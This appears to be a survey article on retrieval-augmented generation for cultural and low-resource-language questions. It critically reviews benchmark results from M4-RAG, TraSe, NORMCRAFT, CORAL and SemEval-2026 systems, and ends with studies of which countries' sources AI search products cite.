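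The table shows accuracy in percent, taken from the supplement to *M4-RAG*. The system searched with the image and the question together, using the better of two retrievers. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | CVQA, no retrieval | CVQA, retrieval | WorldCuisines, no retrieval | WorldCuisines, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangea 7B | 49.0 | 61.9 | 47.1 | 51.0 |
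| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 56.3 | 63.6 | 46.2 | 51.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.2 | 65.0 | 48.3 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 64.1 | 66.2 | 53.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 68.8 | 71.7 | 60.0 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 73.5 | 72.0 | 65.1 | 63.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.3 | 72.6 | 66.2 | 63.8 |

Anugraha and colleagues conclude that retrieval helps small models but not large ones. This is broadly right, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gained on both sets, and the much smaller Qwen3-VL 8B lost accuracy on food questions. On CVQA, models that scored higher without retrieval generally gained less from it, so a model's prior knowledge may matter more than its size.

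The search method also mattered. When the system captioned the image and searched with the caption, all 11 models did worse on both sets of questions than they did without retrieval.

Anugraha and colleagues had a model rate the relevance of the retrieved passages from 1 to 5. When the average rating was below 2, the models being tested kept only 40% to 60% of the answers they had got right without retrieval. With the most relevant passages, they kept at least 95% and corrected 80% to 90% of their wrong answers. Larger models were less likely to lose right answers, but also less likely to correct wrong ones. Poor passages may not explain all the lost answers, since searches probably fail more often on obscure questions, where a right answer is more likely to have been a lucky guess.

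The researchers also gave the models a text containing the information needed to answer, either in English or translated into the local language. Using the translation instead of the English version lowered Qwen2.5-VL 32B's accuracy on CVQA by as much as 32.4 points for low-resource languages. Pangea lost up to 28.8 points, even though its developers had trained it on multilingual data about many cultures. Because both versions had the same content, these losses reflect how well the models read each language. A text originally written in the local language might still be more useful if it contained facts missing from the English sources.

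### TraSe: 200 questions in Bangla

Ipa, Rony and Islam (2025) studied Bangla (Bengali) in *Empowering Low-Resource Languages*, separating errors in finding a passage from errors in using it. They wrote 200 questions from 27 Bangla Wikipedia articles and used them to test Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. Most of the questions are about public facts, such as who designed the parliament building in Dhaka, and few are about customs.

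Without retrieval, the model answered 3% to 7% of questions correctly. The TraSe method instructs the model to translate the question and passages into English, answer, and translate the answer back. The model also answers in another way, for example directly in Bangla, and then chooses between the two answers. TraSe's best score was 34% with automatic retrieval and 63% when people supplied the right passages by hand.

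The "human help" therefore replaced the retriever and did not correct the answers. Poor retrieval accounts for a loss of about 30 points, and the model still got 37% of the questions wrong when given the right passages. Ipa and colleagues also accepted answers in English, so the share of answers useful to someone who reads only Bangla may be lower.

With 200 questions, the margin of error for a score p is about

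1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / 200)

or 6.6 points either way at 34% and 6.7 at 63%. The gap between automatic and hand-picked passages is far too large to be chance. Differences between versions of TraSe, such as 34% against 33%, mean nothing. The true margins are probably wider, because the 200 questions come from only 27 articles and are not independent.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is, also made a large difference. Ipa and colleagues tried six values and kept the best one. Accuracy with hand-picked passages varied by 16 points, from 35% to 51%, which is more than the 12 points that TraSe then added. They apparently chose the temperature using the same 200 questions as the final test, which would make the final scores slightly too high. The study is good evidence that retrieval was a major obstacle for this system, but it can't show how large the obstacle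 is for current models or other low-resource languages.

### NORMCRAFT: retrieved or generated norms

A system can also have a language model generate the relevant cultural knowledge instead of retrieving it. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to state the social norms that apply to a situation, which a second model, Qwen3.5-4B, then used to answer the user. For example, an answer to a request for sunscreen advice may need to mention what clothing is acceptable locally.

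For comparison, three statements were retrieved from the generator's own training material. Another language model checked the answers against reference norms. Coverage is the percentage of answers with at least one matching norm. Faithfulness is the average percentage of an answer's claims about norms that match.

| What the answering model received | SafeWorld coverage | SafeWorld faithfulness | CultureBank coverage | CultureBank faithfulness |
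|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 52.4 | 31.7 | 81.3 | 17.2 |
| Statements retrieved by shared words | 50.9 | 30.8 | 45.3 | 13.5 |
| Statements retrieved by embedding | 49.1 | 27.8 | 50.1 | 15.4 |
| Norms from the untrained generator | 72.7 | 43.4 | 67.7 | 18.6 |
| The same, after three examples | 74.1 | 49.3 | 74.9 | 23.7 |
| Norms from the trained generator | 76.8 | 53.2 | 81.6 | 28.1 |

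Retrieval lowered every score, and on CultureBank it cut coverage by more than 30 points. But the collection had only 2,016 statements, derived from 610 norms for 124 countries and regions. With about five norms for each, a search would usually return statements about another country or situation. Zhang and colleagues included retrieval to check whether access to the training norms alone explained their gains. The experiment does not show that generated norms would beat a large, thorough collection.

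It is also unclear how much the special training matters. On SafeWorld, the untrained generator already produced most of the improvement, perhaps because it is over twice the size of the answering model and contains more knowledge. When two people rated answers to 50 SafeWorld questions, the untrained generator with three examples scored slightly higher than the trained one (75% against 73% for coverage), a difference well within the margin of error.

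*LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) also had language models generate cultural knowledge and added it to prompts. Statements in the local language helped most, unlike the translated texts in M4-RAG. The difference may arise because a model writing in Indonesian generates information that it would not generate in English. However, a model can't supply a custom missing from its training data, and if it invents one, the user has no source to check.

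### When retrieval helped

Retrieval helped most when the collection contained the answer and the model had not already learned it. Both conditions held in the tests of small models on LatamQA and in Bangla. The knowledge base that Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues built often lacked the answer, while the largest models in M4-RAG had already learned much of what the search could return. Web search covers far more than any purpose-built collection, but it helped little on MSQA.

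These two conditions were not enough when the model read the language poorly, as with Bangla. The task also mattered, since all the large gains came on questions with a short factual answer. There is no good evidence yet that retrieval improves stories or other long texts.

Retrieval did the most harm when nothing in the collection was relevant but the system still gave the model the nearest match, as in NORMCRAFT. A relevance check can limit this harm. In Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues' BLEnD test of three models, discarding irrelevant entries worked better overall than keeping them, although GPT-4o-mini did best when it kept them all.

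Developers can check the main conditions before they build anything. They can gather questions from people in the region, see how many the model answers correctly without retrieval, and ask a local reader whether the document collection answers the rest. They can then give the model the right passages by hand, as Ipa and colleagues did, to see the most a better retriever could achieve.

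## Systems that choose where to search

A system can keep local pages from being outnumbered by choosing, for each question, which collections to search. In April 2026, Lee and colleagues presented CORAL, a system in which a language model makes that choice. Earlier systems that search in several rounds mostly reword the query and keep searching the same collection. Lee and colleagues use the term "retrieval-condition misalignment" for a search whose collection or query doesn't suit the place the question is about. They argue that rewording the query cannot correct this misalignment when local evidence is missing from the collection or outnumbered by globally prevalent sources.

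The argument is certainly right when the collection lacks the evidence. It is less clear when the evidence is present but outnumbered by other pages, because a better query can raise a local page's score. DELTA, for example, gained accuracy by adding names and translations to the query while searching the same pooled corpus. Only experiments can therefore show whether changing the collection or the query helps more.

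### The loop, step by step

CORAL uses one large model as both a planner that decides where to search and a critic that judges the results. Lee and colleagues tried two open models from 2025 in both roles, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. A separate, much smaller generator writes the answer. The system can search Wikipedia in 13 languages, with each language as its own collection.

1. The planner reads the question and chooses up to three languages. It must include the language of the question and may add others that fit the content. Its instructions forbid adding a language "just in case".
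2. The retriever fetches the five documents closest to the query from each chosen language, so up to 15 in total.
3. The critic gives each document four scores and a short comment, and the system discards documents that score too low.
4. The critic decides whether the remaining documents are enough to answer the question.
5. If they are not, the critic explains what is missing. The planner then has to change the languages, the query or both, and the search starts again at step 2.

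When the loop ends, the generator receives the five highest-scoring documents from all rounds.

If the planner chose the local language, CORAL considers five pages from that language's collection in step 2, however small the collection is.

The planner has to infer the place from the question, and the tests made this easy. BLEnD questions name the country or region, and CLIcK questions are in Korean and concern Korean culture. The results therefore don't show how the planner would handle a Spanish question about the drinking age that names no country. Choosing the Spanish collection wouldn't help much with such a question, because the collection covers Bolivia, Mexico and Spain.

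### How the critic scores a document

The critic rates relevance, usefulness, clarity and compatibility from 0 to 5. Compatibility means how well a document fits the question in language, culture and subject area. The total is

total = relevance + 0.5 · (usefulness + clarity + compatibility)

The highest possible total is 12.5. The system keeps a document only if each of the four scores is at least 2 and the total is at least 6.

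For the question about jesa, the Korean ancestral rite, the pooled search found general Korean pages about rites but missed the page that gives the number of bows. Lee and colleagues don't print the real scores, so the ones here are invented. If the critic gives one of the general pages 4 for relevance, 1 for usefulness, 3 for clarity and 5 for compatibility, its total is 4 + 0.5 · (1 + 3 + 5) = 8.5. That is well above 6, but the system still discards the page because it scores below 2 for usefulness. If the page about the two bows gets 5, 5, 4 and 5, its total is 12 and the system keeps it.

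The formula gives little weight to place. Compatibility contributes at most 2.5 of the 12.5 points, and that score combines culture with language. For a question about school lunches in Korea, a detailed page on American lunches might score 5, 4, 5 and 2, totalling 10.5. A page with little detail on Korean lunches might score 4, 3, 3 and 5, totalling 9.5, and would rank lower. A good critic would avoid this by giving the American page less than 2 for usefulness or compatibility, so the system depends more on the critic's judgement than on the formula.

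The jesa example compares CORAL only with a pooled search. A plain search of Korean Wikipedia might have found the same page.

### Results with a small generator

The main test used Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from 2024, as the generator. On BLEnD questions about places with low-resource languages, the best of the usual set-ups averaged 57.83%, while CORAL, with Qwen3-235B as planner and critic, averaged 61.83%. The table breaks these averages down by the five languages. "Best usual search" means whichever of the three standard search set-ups did best for that language.

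| Language | Questions | No retrieval | Best usual search | CORAL with GPT-OSS-120B | CORAL with Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 335 | 46.87 | 53.73 | 53.73 | 55.82 |
| Assamese | 358 | 58.66 | 56.15 | 56.70 | 60.34 |
| Azerbaijani | 325 | 63.69 | 67.38 | 69.54 | 68.00 |
| Hausa | 249 | 51.00 | 51.41 | 54.22 | 58.23 |
| Sundanese | 286 | 58.04 | 62.59 | 68.18 | 66.78 |

The gains that Lee and colleagues quote in the text don't always match their tables. Their headline result is a gain of up to 3.58 points on low-resource languages, but the tables give that figure for mid-resource languages (from 66.83 to 70.41) and 4.00 for low-resource ones. They also report a gain of 3.91 points on CLIcK, where the table gives 2.82 (from 56.06 to 58.88). CORAL still scored higher, but the tables are the safer source for the size of its gains.

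The Sundanese gain, from 62.59 to 68.18, amounts to 16 more correct answers out of 286. Dividing each score's margin of error by 1.96 gives standard errors of about 2.9 and 2.8 points. If the scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference would be about 4 points, and a gain of 5.6 could easily be due to chance. Both systems answered the same questions, so a paired test would be more precise. The gain would be statistically significant on that test if exactly one system was right on about 66 questions or fewer. Lee and colleagues don't report how many such questions there were.

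The low-resource average is more reliable because it covers 1,553 questions. Each average has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a 4-point gain is unlikely to be chance. But the planner's output also varies randomly between runs, and the researchers report no repeated runs.

### Other generators, and why Sundanese gained most

Lee and colleagues repeated the test with six generators of 1 to 14 billion parameters. With every generator, CORAL had a higher average score across all the BLEnD languages than any of the usual set-ups. Its gains were much less consistent for low-resource languages. With Qwen3-8B as the generator and GPT-OSS-120B as the planner, the Sundanese score rose from 62.59 without retrieval to 71.68 with CORAL, but the average for the other four low-resource languages barely changed, from 59.0 to 58.9. With the 14-billion-parameter Ministral model, CORAL lowered the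 Hausa score from 56.63 without retrieval to 53.82 or 51.41, depending on the planner.

The system may do well on Sundanese because it can also draw on Indonesian documents. For questions about West Java, the planner often chose both languages, and the share of Indonesian documents tended to rise after the critic filtered the results. Indonesian Wikipedia is far larger than the Sundanese edition, and most of its writers live in the same country as Sundanese speakers. The 13 collections include no comparable language for Amharic or Hausa, and they leave out Bengali and Hindi, which might have helped with questions about Assam. If this explanation is right, which collections are available matters as much as how well the planner chooses among them.

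### What each part contributed

The next table compares fixed collections with the planner's choices, using Llama-3.2-3B as the generator and Qwen3-235B as the planner. The BLEnD columns group places by how well resourced their languages are.

| What the system searched | Low | Mid | High | CLIcK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.65 | 63.06 | 69.29 | 48.10 |
| The culture's own Wikipedia | 51.89 | 60.77 | 67.43 | 53.53 |
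| Its own and the English Wikipedia | 56.06 | 65.94 | 71.22 | 54.20 |
| All 13 Wikipedias pooled | 56.55 | 65.92 | 69.84 | 50.78 |
| Wikipedias chosen by the planner | 59.64 | 69.70 | 71.64 | 57.40 |
| The same, with query rewriting | 61.83 | 70.41 | 72.78 | 58.88 |

On low-resource questions, searching only the culture's own Wikipedia lowered accuracy by almost four points compared with not searching. Lee and colleagues suggest that a sparse collection returns weak evidence, which misleads the generator. Scarcity can't be the only reason, because accuracy also fell for high-resource languages such as Spanish and Chinese. In most cases, a very small model also had to answer an English question from passages in another language. On CLIcK, where the questions and passages were both in Korean, searching the culture's own Wikipedia raised accuracy by more than five points.

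Adding the local Wikipedia to the English one changed the score on low-resource questions only slightly, from 56.80 to 56.06. A developer who knows the user's country therefore can't match CORAL's results just by searching in English and the local language.

The planner's choices raised accuracy in every column, and did so with GPT-OSS-120B too. But this step seems to include the critic, which reads up to 15 candidates and rejects the poor ones, while the fixed searches pass on the top five. Lee and colleagues don't report a pooled search with the same critic, so some of the gain may come from the filtering rather than the planner's choice of languages.

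Rewriting the query raised accuracy in all four columns with Qwen3-235B and in three with GPT-OSS-120B, where the mid-resource score fell from 70.06 to 69.10. On low-resource questions, rewriting added 2.2 to 2.4 points, and the planner's choice of collections added 1.6 to 3.1. For these languages, the wording of the query therefore seems to matter about as much as the choice of collection. There is no result for a pooled search with rewriting, which would have tested the central argument directly.

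To see what the planner changed, Lee and colleagues classified 158 rewritten queries from 100 CLIcK questions. About 54% were narrower than the original query, for instance because they added a missing detail. Another 33% were paraphrases, and the rest were broader.

One of their examples suggests that some of the gain may have come from rewriting the query without the wrong answer options, which a real user's question would not contain. For "What region in the US is usually associated with oil?", the first search returned pages about an Algerian oil town, an Albanian oil field and places called Andalus. The critic rejected them all. The planner then wrote a clearer question about American oil production, and the search found pages on Texas. A good embedding model would be unlikely to return Andalus for a question about American oil, so the first query probably included the answer options.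 The wrong options in BLEnD come from other countries, and Andalusia is known for olive oil.

### A very large helper for a small model

CORAL's results are hard to interpret mainly because its planner and critic are 40 to 80 times the size of its 3-billion-parameter generator. A large model that can already answer how many times people bow at jesa can put the right terms into the query and pick the page that contains the answer, so the generator only has to copy it. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the large model's own knowledge.

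Lee and colleagues don't report how well the planner answers the questions alone, which would be the obvious baseline. Results from SemEval-2026 Task 7, a competition built on an enlarged BLEnD, suggest that the planner would beat the whole system. The organisers, Ousidhoum and colleagues, tested a Qwen3 model without retrieval on the original multiple-choice questions. It scored about 68% on Ethiopia, 76% on Northern Nigeria and 85% on average. The best CORAL set-up with the 3-billion-parameter generator scored 56%, 58% and 68%. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different selections of the questions and the organisers don't give the size of their Qwen3 model. That model may also have seen the benchmark in training. Still, these differences alone can't easily explain an average gap of 17 points.

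Two further results in the CORAL study fit this explanation without proving it:

- When the generator received only the best document instead of five, its low-resource average fell by just half a point, from 61.8 to 61.3. The critic's first choice therefore carried nearly all the benefit.
- Weaker generators gained more. Compared with no retrieval, CORAL's best BLEnD average was 8.6 points higher for Qwen3-1.7B but only 2.5 points higher for Qwen3-8B.

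Both results would also be expected if CORAL simply found good documents. One good page can be enough to answer a question, and a model with less knowledge benefits more from it, as the image-based tests in M4-RAG also suggest.

With generators of the same size, CORAL scored up to 12.14 points higher than Self-RAG, although it scored lower in Assamese. Self-RAG is an earlier method that trains a model to decide when to search and to judge what it finds. The comparison is inconclusive because Self-RAG worked without help from a large model.

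Using a 3-billion-parameter planner would show how much the method achieves without a larger model's knowledge. Another useful test would be to have the large model write a short note from memory and give the generator that note instead of the documents. If the note worked as well as the documents, the search would be adding little to accuracy. Search could still be useful for providing sources that users can check and facts newer than the model's training data.

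### What the extra rounds cost

Each round needs one call to the planner and one to check sufficiency. The critic's instructions are to rate one document at a time, so there may be up to 15 scoring calls as well. A plain RAG system makes one call to the generator.

Lee and colleagues report an average of 1.34 rounds per question on BLEnD and 1.52 on CLIcK, but say the documents finally used came, on average, from rounds 1.56 and 1.82 respectively. This is impossible if the first figures count every round. The figures would be consistent if the first pair left out the initial search, and the 158 rewrites for 100 CLIcK questions support this reading. A question would then take about two and a half searches on average.

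The planner and critic used an average of 1,807 tokens (word pieces) per question on BLEnD and 21,548 on CLIcK. This twelvefold difference is surprising because the number of rounds was so similar. The BLEnD figure looks too low to include all of the models' input, since the scoring instructions alone are several hundred tokens long. The CLIcK figure is probably the better guide to how many tokens a developer would pay for. Lee and colleagues don't report waiting times, which matter as much in a live product.

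### Simpler designs at SemEval-2026

SemEval-2026 Task 7 covered 33 language-region pairs, with one track for short answers and another for multiple choice. Participants could use any system but could not train on the questions. Of the 62 teams that made final submissions, 19 described their systems, and several of those used some form of region-aware retrieval.

Simorgh, which Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026), in *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7*, describe, needs no planner. It gives each document a score for shared words, using BM25, and another for similarity of meaning, and adds a bonus when the text mentions the region:

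score = (0.4 · BM25 + 0.6 · similarity) · (1 + bonus)

The bonus is 0.3 if the region appears in the text and 0 otherwise. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. A page on Real Madrid with 0.5 for words and 0.8 for meaning gets 0.68. A page on the Ethiopian Coffee club with 0.6 and 0.5 gets 0.54, but if it mentions Ethiopia, the bonus raises its score to 0.70 and it ranks first. The five best documents go to Qwen3-14B, which picks one of the four options.

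The method needs little computation and is easy to inspect, and unlike CORAL's formula it scores place directly. However, a page that mentions Ethiopia in passing gets the full bonus, while a page about Addis Ababa that never names the country gets none. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may fail when a text doesn't name the region. They also say retrieval made results more stable across languages, but they give no scores for the same model without retrieval.

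The table shows average multiple-choice scores on the 14 newly collected sets of questions, which models are less likely to have seen in training.

| System | Uses retrieval | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GUIR (GPT-5-mini, with votes and debates between copies) | No | 94.81 |
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | No | 92.69 |
| Qwen3, simple prompt | No | 89.59 |
| CultRAG | Yes | 82.72 |
| Models Without Borders (web search adapted to place and language) | Yes | 82.25 |
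| Simorgh | Yes | 77.02 |

The systems without retrieval scored higher, but they also used different models, so the table doesn't show that retrieval lowered scores. In these results, region-aware search didn't make up for a weaker model. The CultRAG team compared its own system with and without retrieval. According to Ousidhoum and colleagues, retrieval helped with questions about Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes lowered accuracy on questions about the United Kingdom and the United States.

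Retrieval looked better on short answers, where the team king001 came first. Its system identified the region in the question, retrieved passages about that region and had GPT-5.2 write the answer. On the new questions it averaged 59.5%, the same as GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt and no search. It did better than GPT-4.1 in Basque (56.4% against 46.0%) and Irish (48.8% against 41.0%), but worse in Singaporean Tamil (51.0% against 65.2%). Since the two systems used different models, these gaps may have little to do with retrieval.

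### FLANS: a small knowledge base and live search

*FLANS at SemEval-2026 task 7* (Bogdanova, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems for English, Spanish and Chinese that run on an ordinary laptop. The first searches about 700 short Wikipedia extracts and 200 facts the team wrote by hand, such as official currencies. The second starts with a live search on DuckDuckGo and falls back on a Wikipedia summary. It can also search a small database about the country, built from Wikipedia pages on topics such as its food and history. The model should answer only if the retrieved text supports the answer, and otherwise the system returns no answer.

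Each question in the competition comes with a code such as "es-MX", for Spanish in Mexico. FLANS uses the code to choose the database and the language model, so it does not have to infer the country. A product could do the same with a user's stated location, but the code makes the test easier than most real searches.

The team compared the second system with and without the country databases. On multiple choice, the databases raised the Chinese score from 83.33% to 91.67% and lowered the Spanish score from 72.22% to 61.11%. On short answers, they lowered the Chinese score from 66.67% to 33.33%. The team suspects that the Spanish database introduced noise. But the percentages equal simple fractions, such as 10/12 and 11/12 for Chinese multiple choice and 13/18 and 11/18 for Spanish, so the tests may have had only a dozen or so questions per language. If so, the multiple-choice differences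 could come from one question in Chinese and two in Spanish.

Bogdanova and colleagues report no results of their own for low-resource languages, so FLANS shows that a local system is affordable but not that it works for the languages that most need one.

### The gaps that remained

Bayrami Asl Tekanlou and colleagues report that Simorgh still did badly in Amharic, Hausa and Sundanese. On the original multiple-choice questions, it scored about 55% on Ethiopia and 60% on Northern Nigeria, compared with 85% on the United States. CORAL narrowed the gap for its small generator but didn't close it. With Qwen3-235B as the planner, CORAL scored 55.8% for Amharic, 58.2% for Hausa and 66.8% for Sundanese, compared with 78.7% for English.

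The gap is wider for short answers, even for a large model without retrieval. GPT-4.1 gave an accepted answer to 35.4% of the questions about Ethiopia in Amharic and 32.4% of those about Northern Nigeria in Hausa, but 80.2% of those about the United States. When the questions about Ethiopia were in English, its score rose only to 42.2%, so the model's weak Amharic explains only a small part of the difference.

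Even a perfect planner may not close the whole gap, because Wikipedia doesn't cover everything the questions ask about. Lee and colleagues don't say how many of their test questions this affects.

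## Which sources live AI search products cite

CORAL, Simorgh and FLANS are research systems. Most people get retrieval-augmented answers from products such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google search results. Outsiders can't see how these products choose sources, but they can ask questions and count how many of the cited sources come from each country.

### News about nine Latin American countries

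For their November study *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) collected 1,901 news events from April and May 2025 in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, El Salvador, Haiti, Mexico, Peru and Venezuela. They used GPT-4o mini to turn each headline into a question and translate it into Spanish, Portuguese or, for Haiti, French. They then sent the questions to three search engines (Google, Bing and Yahoo) and four language models with web search.

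They varied the language and the location separately, which gives four kinds of user. A local asks from the country in its language, and a tourist asks from there in English. A member of the diaspora asks from the United States in the country's language, and a foreigner asks from the United States in English. For each response, they calculated the share of news outlets from the country of the event, then averaged the shares:

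D = (1/n) · Σ (domestic outlets in response i / all outlets in response i)

Domestic outlets made up an average of 41.3% of the search engines' results for local users. The table shows how many percentage points each model's share was above or below the search-engine average for the same kind of user.

| Model | Local | Diaspora | Tourist | Foreigner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −3.6 | +1.5 | +5.9 | +3.4 |
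| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −9.2 | −4.1 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| Grok 3 | −9.5 | +2.1 | −7.6 | −2.3 |
| Perplexity Sonar | −11.6 | −1.5 | −3.7 | +1.8 |

All four models gave local users less domestic news than the search engines did. Results for other users were mixed, with GPT-4o mini giving tourists and foreigners more domestic news than the search engines did and Grok giving them less. Three of the differences could be due to chance: Claude's for tourists, Claude's for foreigners, and GPT-4o mini's for the diaspora.

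Kerche and colleagues say the gap may come from the way the model searches, the search service it uses, the ranking of the results or the model's choice among them, and that the cause still has to be identified. For Claude, Grok and Perplexity, however, they counted every page the search returned, whether or not the answer cited it. If those lists are complete, the shortfall arose before the model chose what to cite, so the preference for citing English documents that Ki and colleagues measured would not explain it. For GPT-4o mini, they could count only the cited pages, so its smaller gap isn't strictly comparable with the others.

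Better data may become available. According to Kerche and colleagues, the European Union designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026, which gives approved researchers the right to request data about how it selects sources.

A higher domestic share is not always better, because 771 of the 1,901 events involved more than one country. One question was about who, according to the family of a US Air Force veteran held in Venezuela, had campaigned for his release. Grok's sources included Fox News, NBC and *The New York Times*, which are sensible places to look for an American family's statements. The search engines received the same questions, so such cases don't explain why the models' domestic share was lower. But 100% would still be the wrong target, and Kerche and colleagues also recommend a mix of domestic and international sources.

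The domestic share also varied by country. Only Argentina and Brazil averaged above 50% across the systems, and the share generally rose with the number of websites registered under the country's domain, such as .br for Brazil. This fits the earlier evidence that a shortage of local pages limits what a search can return.

All four models date from early 2025 or before, so the results may not hold for the products people use now. The study also provides little evidence about low-resource languages, since Spanish, Portuguese and French all have plenty of text online. It did not test Haitian Creole, which most Haitians speak.

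### Do AI products use a narrower range of sources?

Kerche and colleagues also measured how often the same outlets came up again. For two responses i and j with sets of outlets Sᵢ and Sⱼ, the chance that an outlet picked at random from each is the same one is

|Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / (|Sᵢ| · |Sⱼ|)

The paper's effective number of outlets is the inverse of the chance that an outlet picked at random from one response matches one picked from another, averaged over all pairs of responses. If any two responses named four outlets each and had one in common, the chance would be 1/16 and the effective number 16. For local users asking about events in one country, GPT-4o mini scored about 16, Perplexity 18, Google 24, Claude 29, Grok 42, Yahoo 45 and Bing 54. A local user who switched from Google to Grok would therefore have seen a wider range of outlets, despite the paper's general conclusion that language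 models narrow it. For questions in English, that conclusion holds for every model when the comparison stays within one country.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in an earlier comparison, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*. They sent almost 56,000 queries, most based on American search trends, to six AI search products and to Google and Bing. The AI products cited fewer pages per answer (4.3 on average, against 10.3 for the search engines) but spread their citations slightly more evenly over websites. Of all the websites in the results, 37% were cited only by the AI products.

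The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Zhang, Ye and colleagues counted all kinds of websites, while Kerche and colleagues counted only news outlets. The length of the source lists probably matters too. Short lists make a system look narrower by effective number, which is three for a system that always names the same three outlets and ten for one that always names the same ten. Zhang, Ye and colleagues used the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is low when no website dominates. Short lists can lower it because many websites then appear only once, which makes a system look more varied.

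In their data, Grok cited no website in 82% of its answers and Gemini cited none in 38%. A count of citations misses these answers, and readers can't use cited sources to tell which country the information came from.

### Health answers from Google and Baidu

In May 2026, Zha and Chang tested the AI summaries at the top of search results (*Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, September 2026). They took the ten most-searched queries on each of 12 health topics, from diabetes to acupuncture, and sent all 120 to Google in English from 11 countries. From four of those countries, they also sent the queries in another language. In China, where the government blocks Google, they used the local search engine Baidu.

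They counted a source as local if its web address ended in the country's code, such as .sg for Singapore. American sites seldom use a country code, so for the United States they counted .gov and .edu addresses and four well-known institutions, including the Mayo Clinic. A separate category covered US and global institutions, such as the World Health Organization. The table shows the percentage of sources cited by Google that were local.

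| Country | Queries in English | Queries in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 48.2 | – |
| United Kingdom | 41.3 | – |
| United States | 33.7 | – |
| Canada | 27.7 | – |
| Japan | 16.6 | 57.5 |
| Singapore | 11.5 | 40.2 |
| Norway | 8.5 | – |
| Malaysia | 4.6 | 42.1 |
| South Korea | 2.7 | 36.4 |
| India | 2.3 | – |
| Nigeria | 0.2 | – |

Zha and Chang conclude that smaller markets get fewer local sources and more from US or international institutions. "Smaller" describes Singapore and Norway but hardly India, with over a billion people. The result matters most in India and Nigeria because English is an official language in both and many people there search in it. At the study's average of about six citations per query, Nigeria's 0.2% amounts to one or two citations in total.

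The true local shares are probably higher, because an Indian hospital's website doesn't count as local if it has a .com address, and neither does the hospital's YouTube channel. The undercount could be large, since YouTube was the most-cited site in many of the countries, and the most-cited channels included MedSurge India and a Toronto hospital network. Kerche and colleagues handled .com addresses better by also checking where an outlet had registered its site and where most of its visitors came from.

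Switching from English to another language raised the local share by a factor of 3.5 in Japan and Singapore, nine in Malaysia and 13.5 in South Korea. The increases in Japan and South Korea are unsurprising, since most pages in Japanese and Korean come from those countries. Zha and Chang describe the second language as each country's native or official one, but they list only Chinese, Japanese and Korean besides English, so the Malaysian queries were apparently in Chinese, not Malay. If so, Google found many local pages in Chinese even though most Chinese pages come from elsewhere, which suggests that it also used the location. The result doesn't show what Google would cite for queries in Malay.

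The study doesn't establish why English queries return so few local pages. Zha and Chang suggest that good local health sites may be scarce or hard to find, or that Google may fall back on well-known institutions when a topic is sensitive. They report fewer local sources for abortion and gender-affirming care than for cancer, but neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison also grouped local institutions with US and global ones, so it measures how often Google cited recognised institutions of any kind, not local ones specifically.

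### When a foreign source is good enough

A citation to the Mayo Clinic does no harm to a Nigerian reader asking about the symptoms of diabetes, because they hardly vary by country. A large foreign institution may also have a clearer and more current page than any local one.

A source that is right for readers in one country can be wrong for readers in another when the answer depends on how each country organises its health care. Indian newborns routinely receive the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis but American newborns don't, so an accurate page about the American schedule would mislead a parent in Mumbai. Specialist care also differs between countries. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* uses 30 cases, written for the study, in which American advice on brain and spine imaging conflicts with that of another country.

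One medical question can involve both general and country-specific information. *GP or ChatGPT?* compared language models with general practitioners on when to prescribe antibiotics. In every country, the models chose the right drug about as often as the doctors did, since much the same antibiotics work everywhere. They were less accurate when a case required country-specific detail, and they often failed to cite the national guidelines correctly.

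In *Beyond the Rubric*, S. Dey and colleagues (2025) give examples from Myna Bolo, a retrieval-based WhatsApp chatbot for women in a poor community in Mumbai. They scored its answers with HealthBench, OpenAI's test for health chatbots, and then looked at why the scores were low.

| Question | Myna Bolo's answer | What the test required |
|---|---|---|
| Which fish are safe in pregnancy? | Rohu, katla and pomfret, all common in India | Fish sold mostly in the US |
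| What does it cost to have an IUD (a contraceptive coil) fitted? | Free in government hospitals; the device costs 150–300 rupees in a pharmacy | US insurance rules and a price in dollars |
| Is it legal to breastfeed in public? | Yes, with advice on using a shawl for privacy | US law and how other countries differ |

The chatbot's answers would serve an Indian reader better than the test's expected answers. But Dey and colleagues chose these examples themselves and don't report how many of the 244 answers had this problem. Another of their examples is a poor argument for local advice. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was depressed, cried every day and wanted medicine or home remedies. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and seeing a doctor. The expected answer named antidepressants, and Dey and colleagues object that these are not available in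 India, "at least without a prescription". Antidepressants require a prescription in the United States too, so the user's location isn't a reason for a chatbot not to name them, though there may be other good reasons.

Local origin doesn't guarantee quality either. Baidu's most-cited health sources were Chinese sites, several of which Baidu runs. Its summaries on traditional Chinese medicine cited about one source each and were more favourable to it than Google's, although they also gave clearer safety warnings. In news, a foreign report may be the only independent one if a government controls the domestic press. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, found that training models on questions and answers for Nigeria could improve their answers if clinicians had selected good material, but that poor material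 could make them worse.

### Election answers: language or place?

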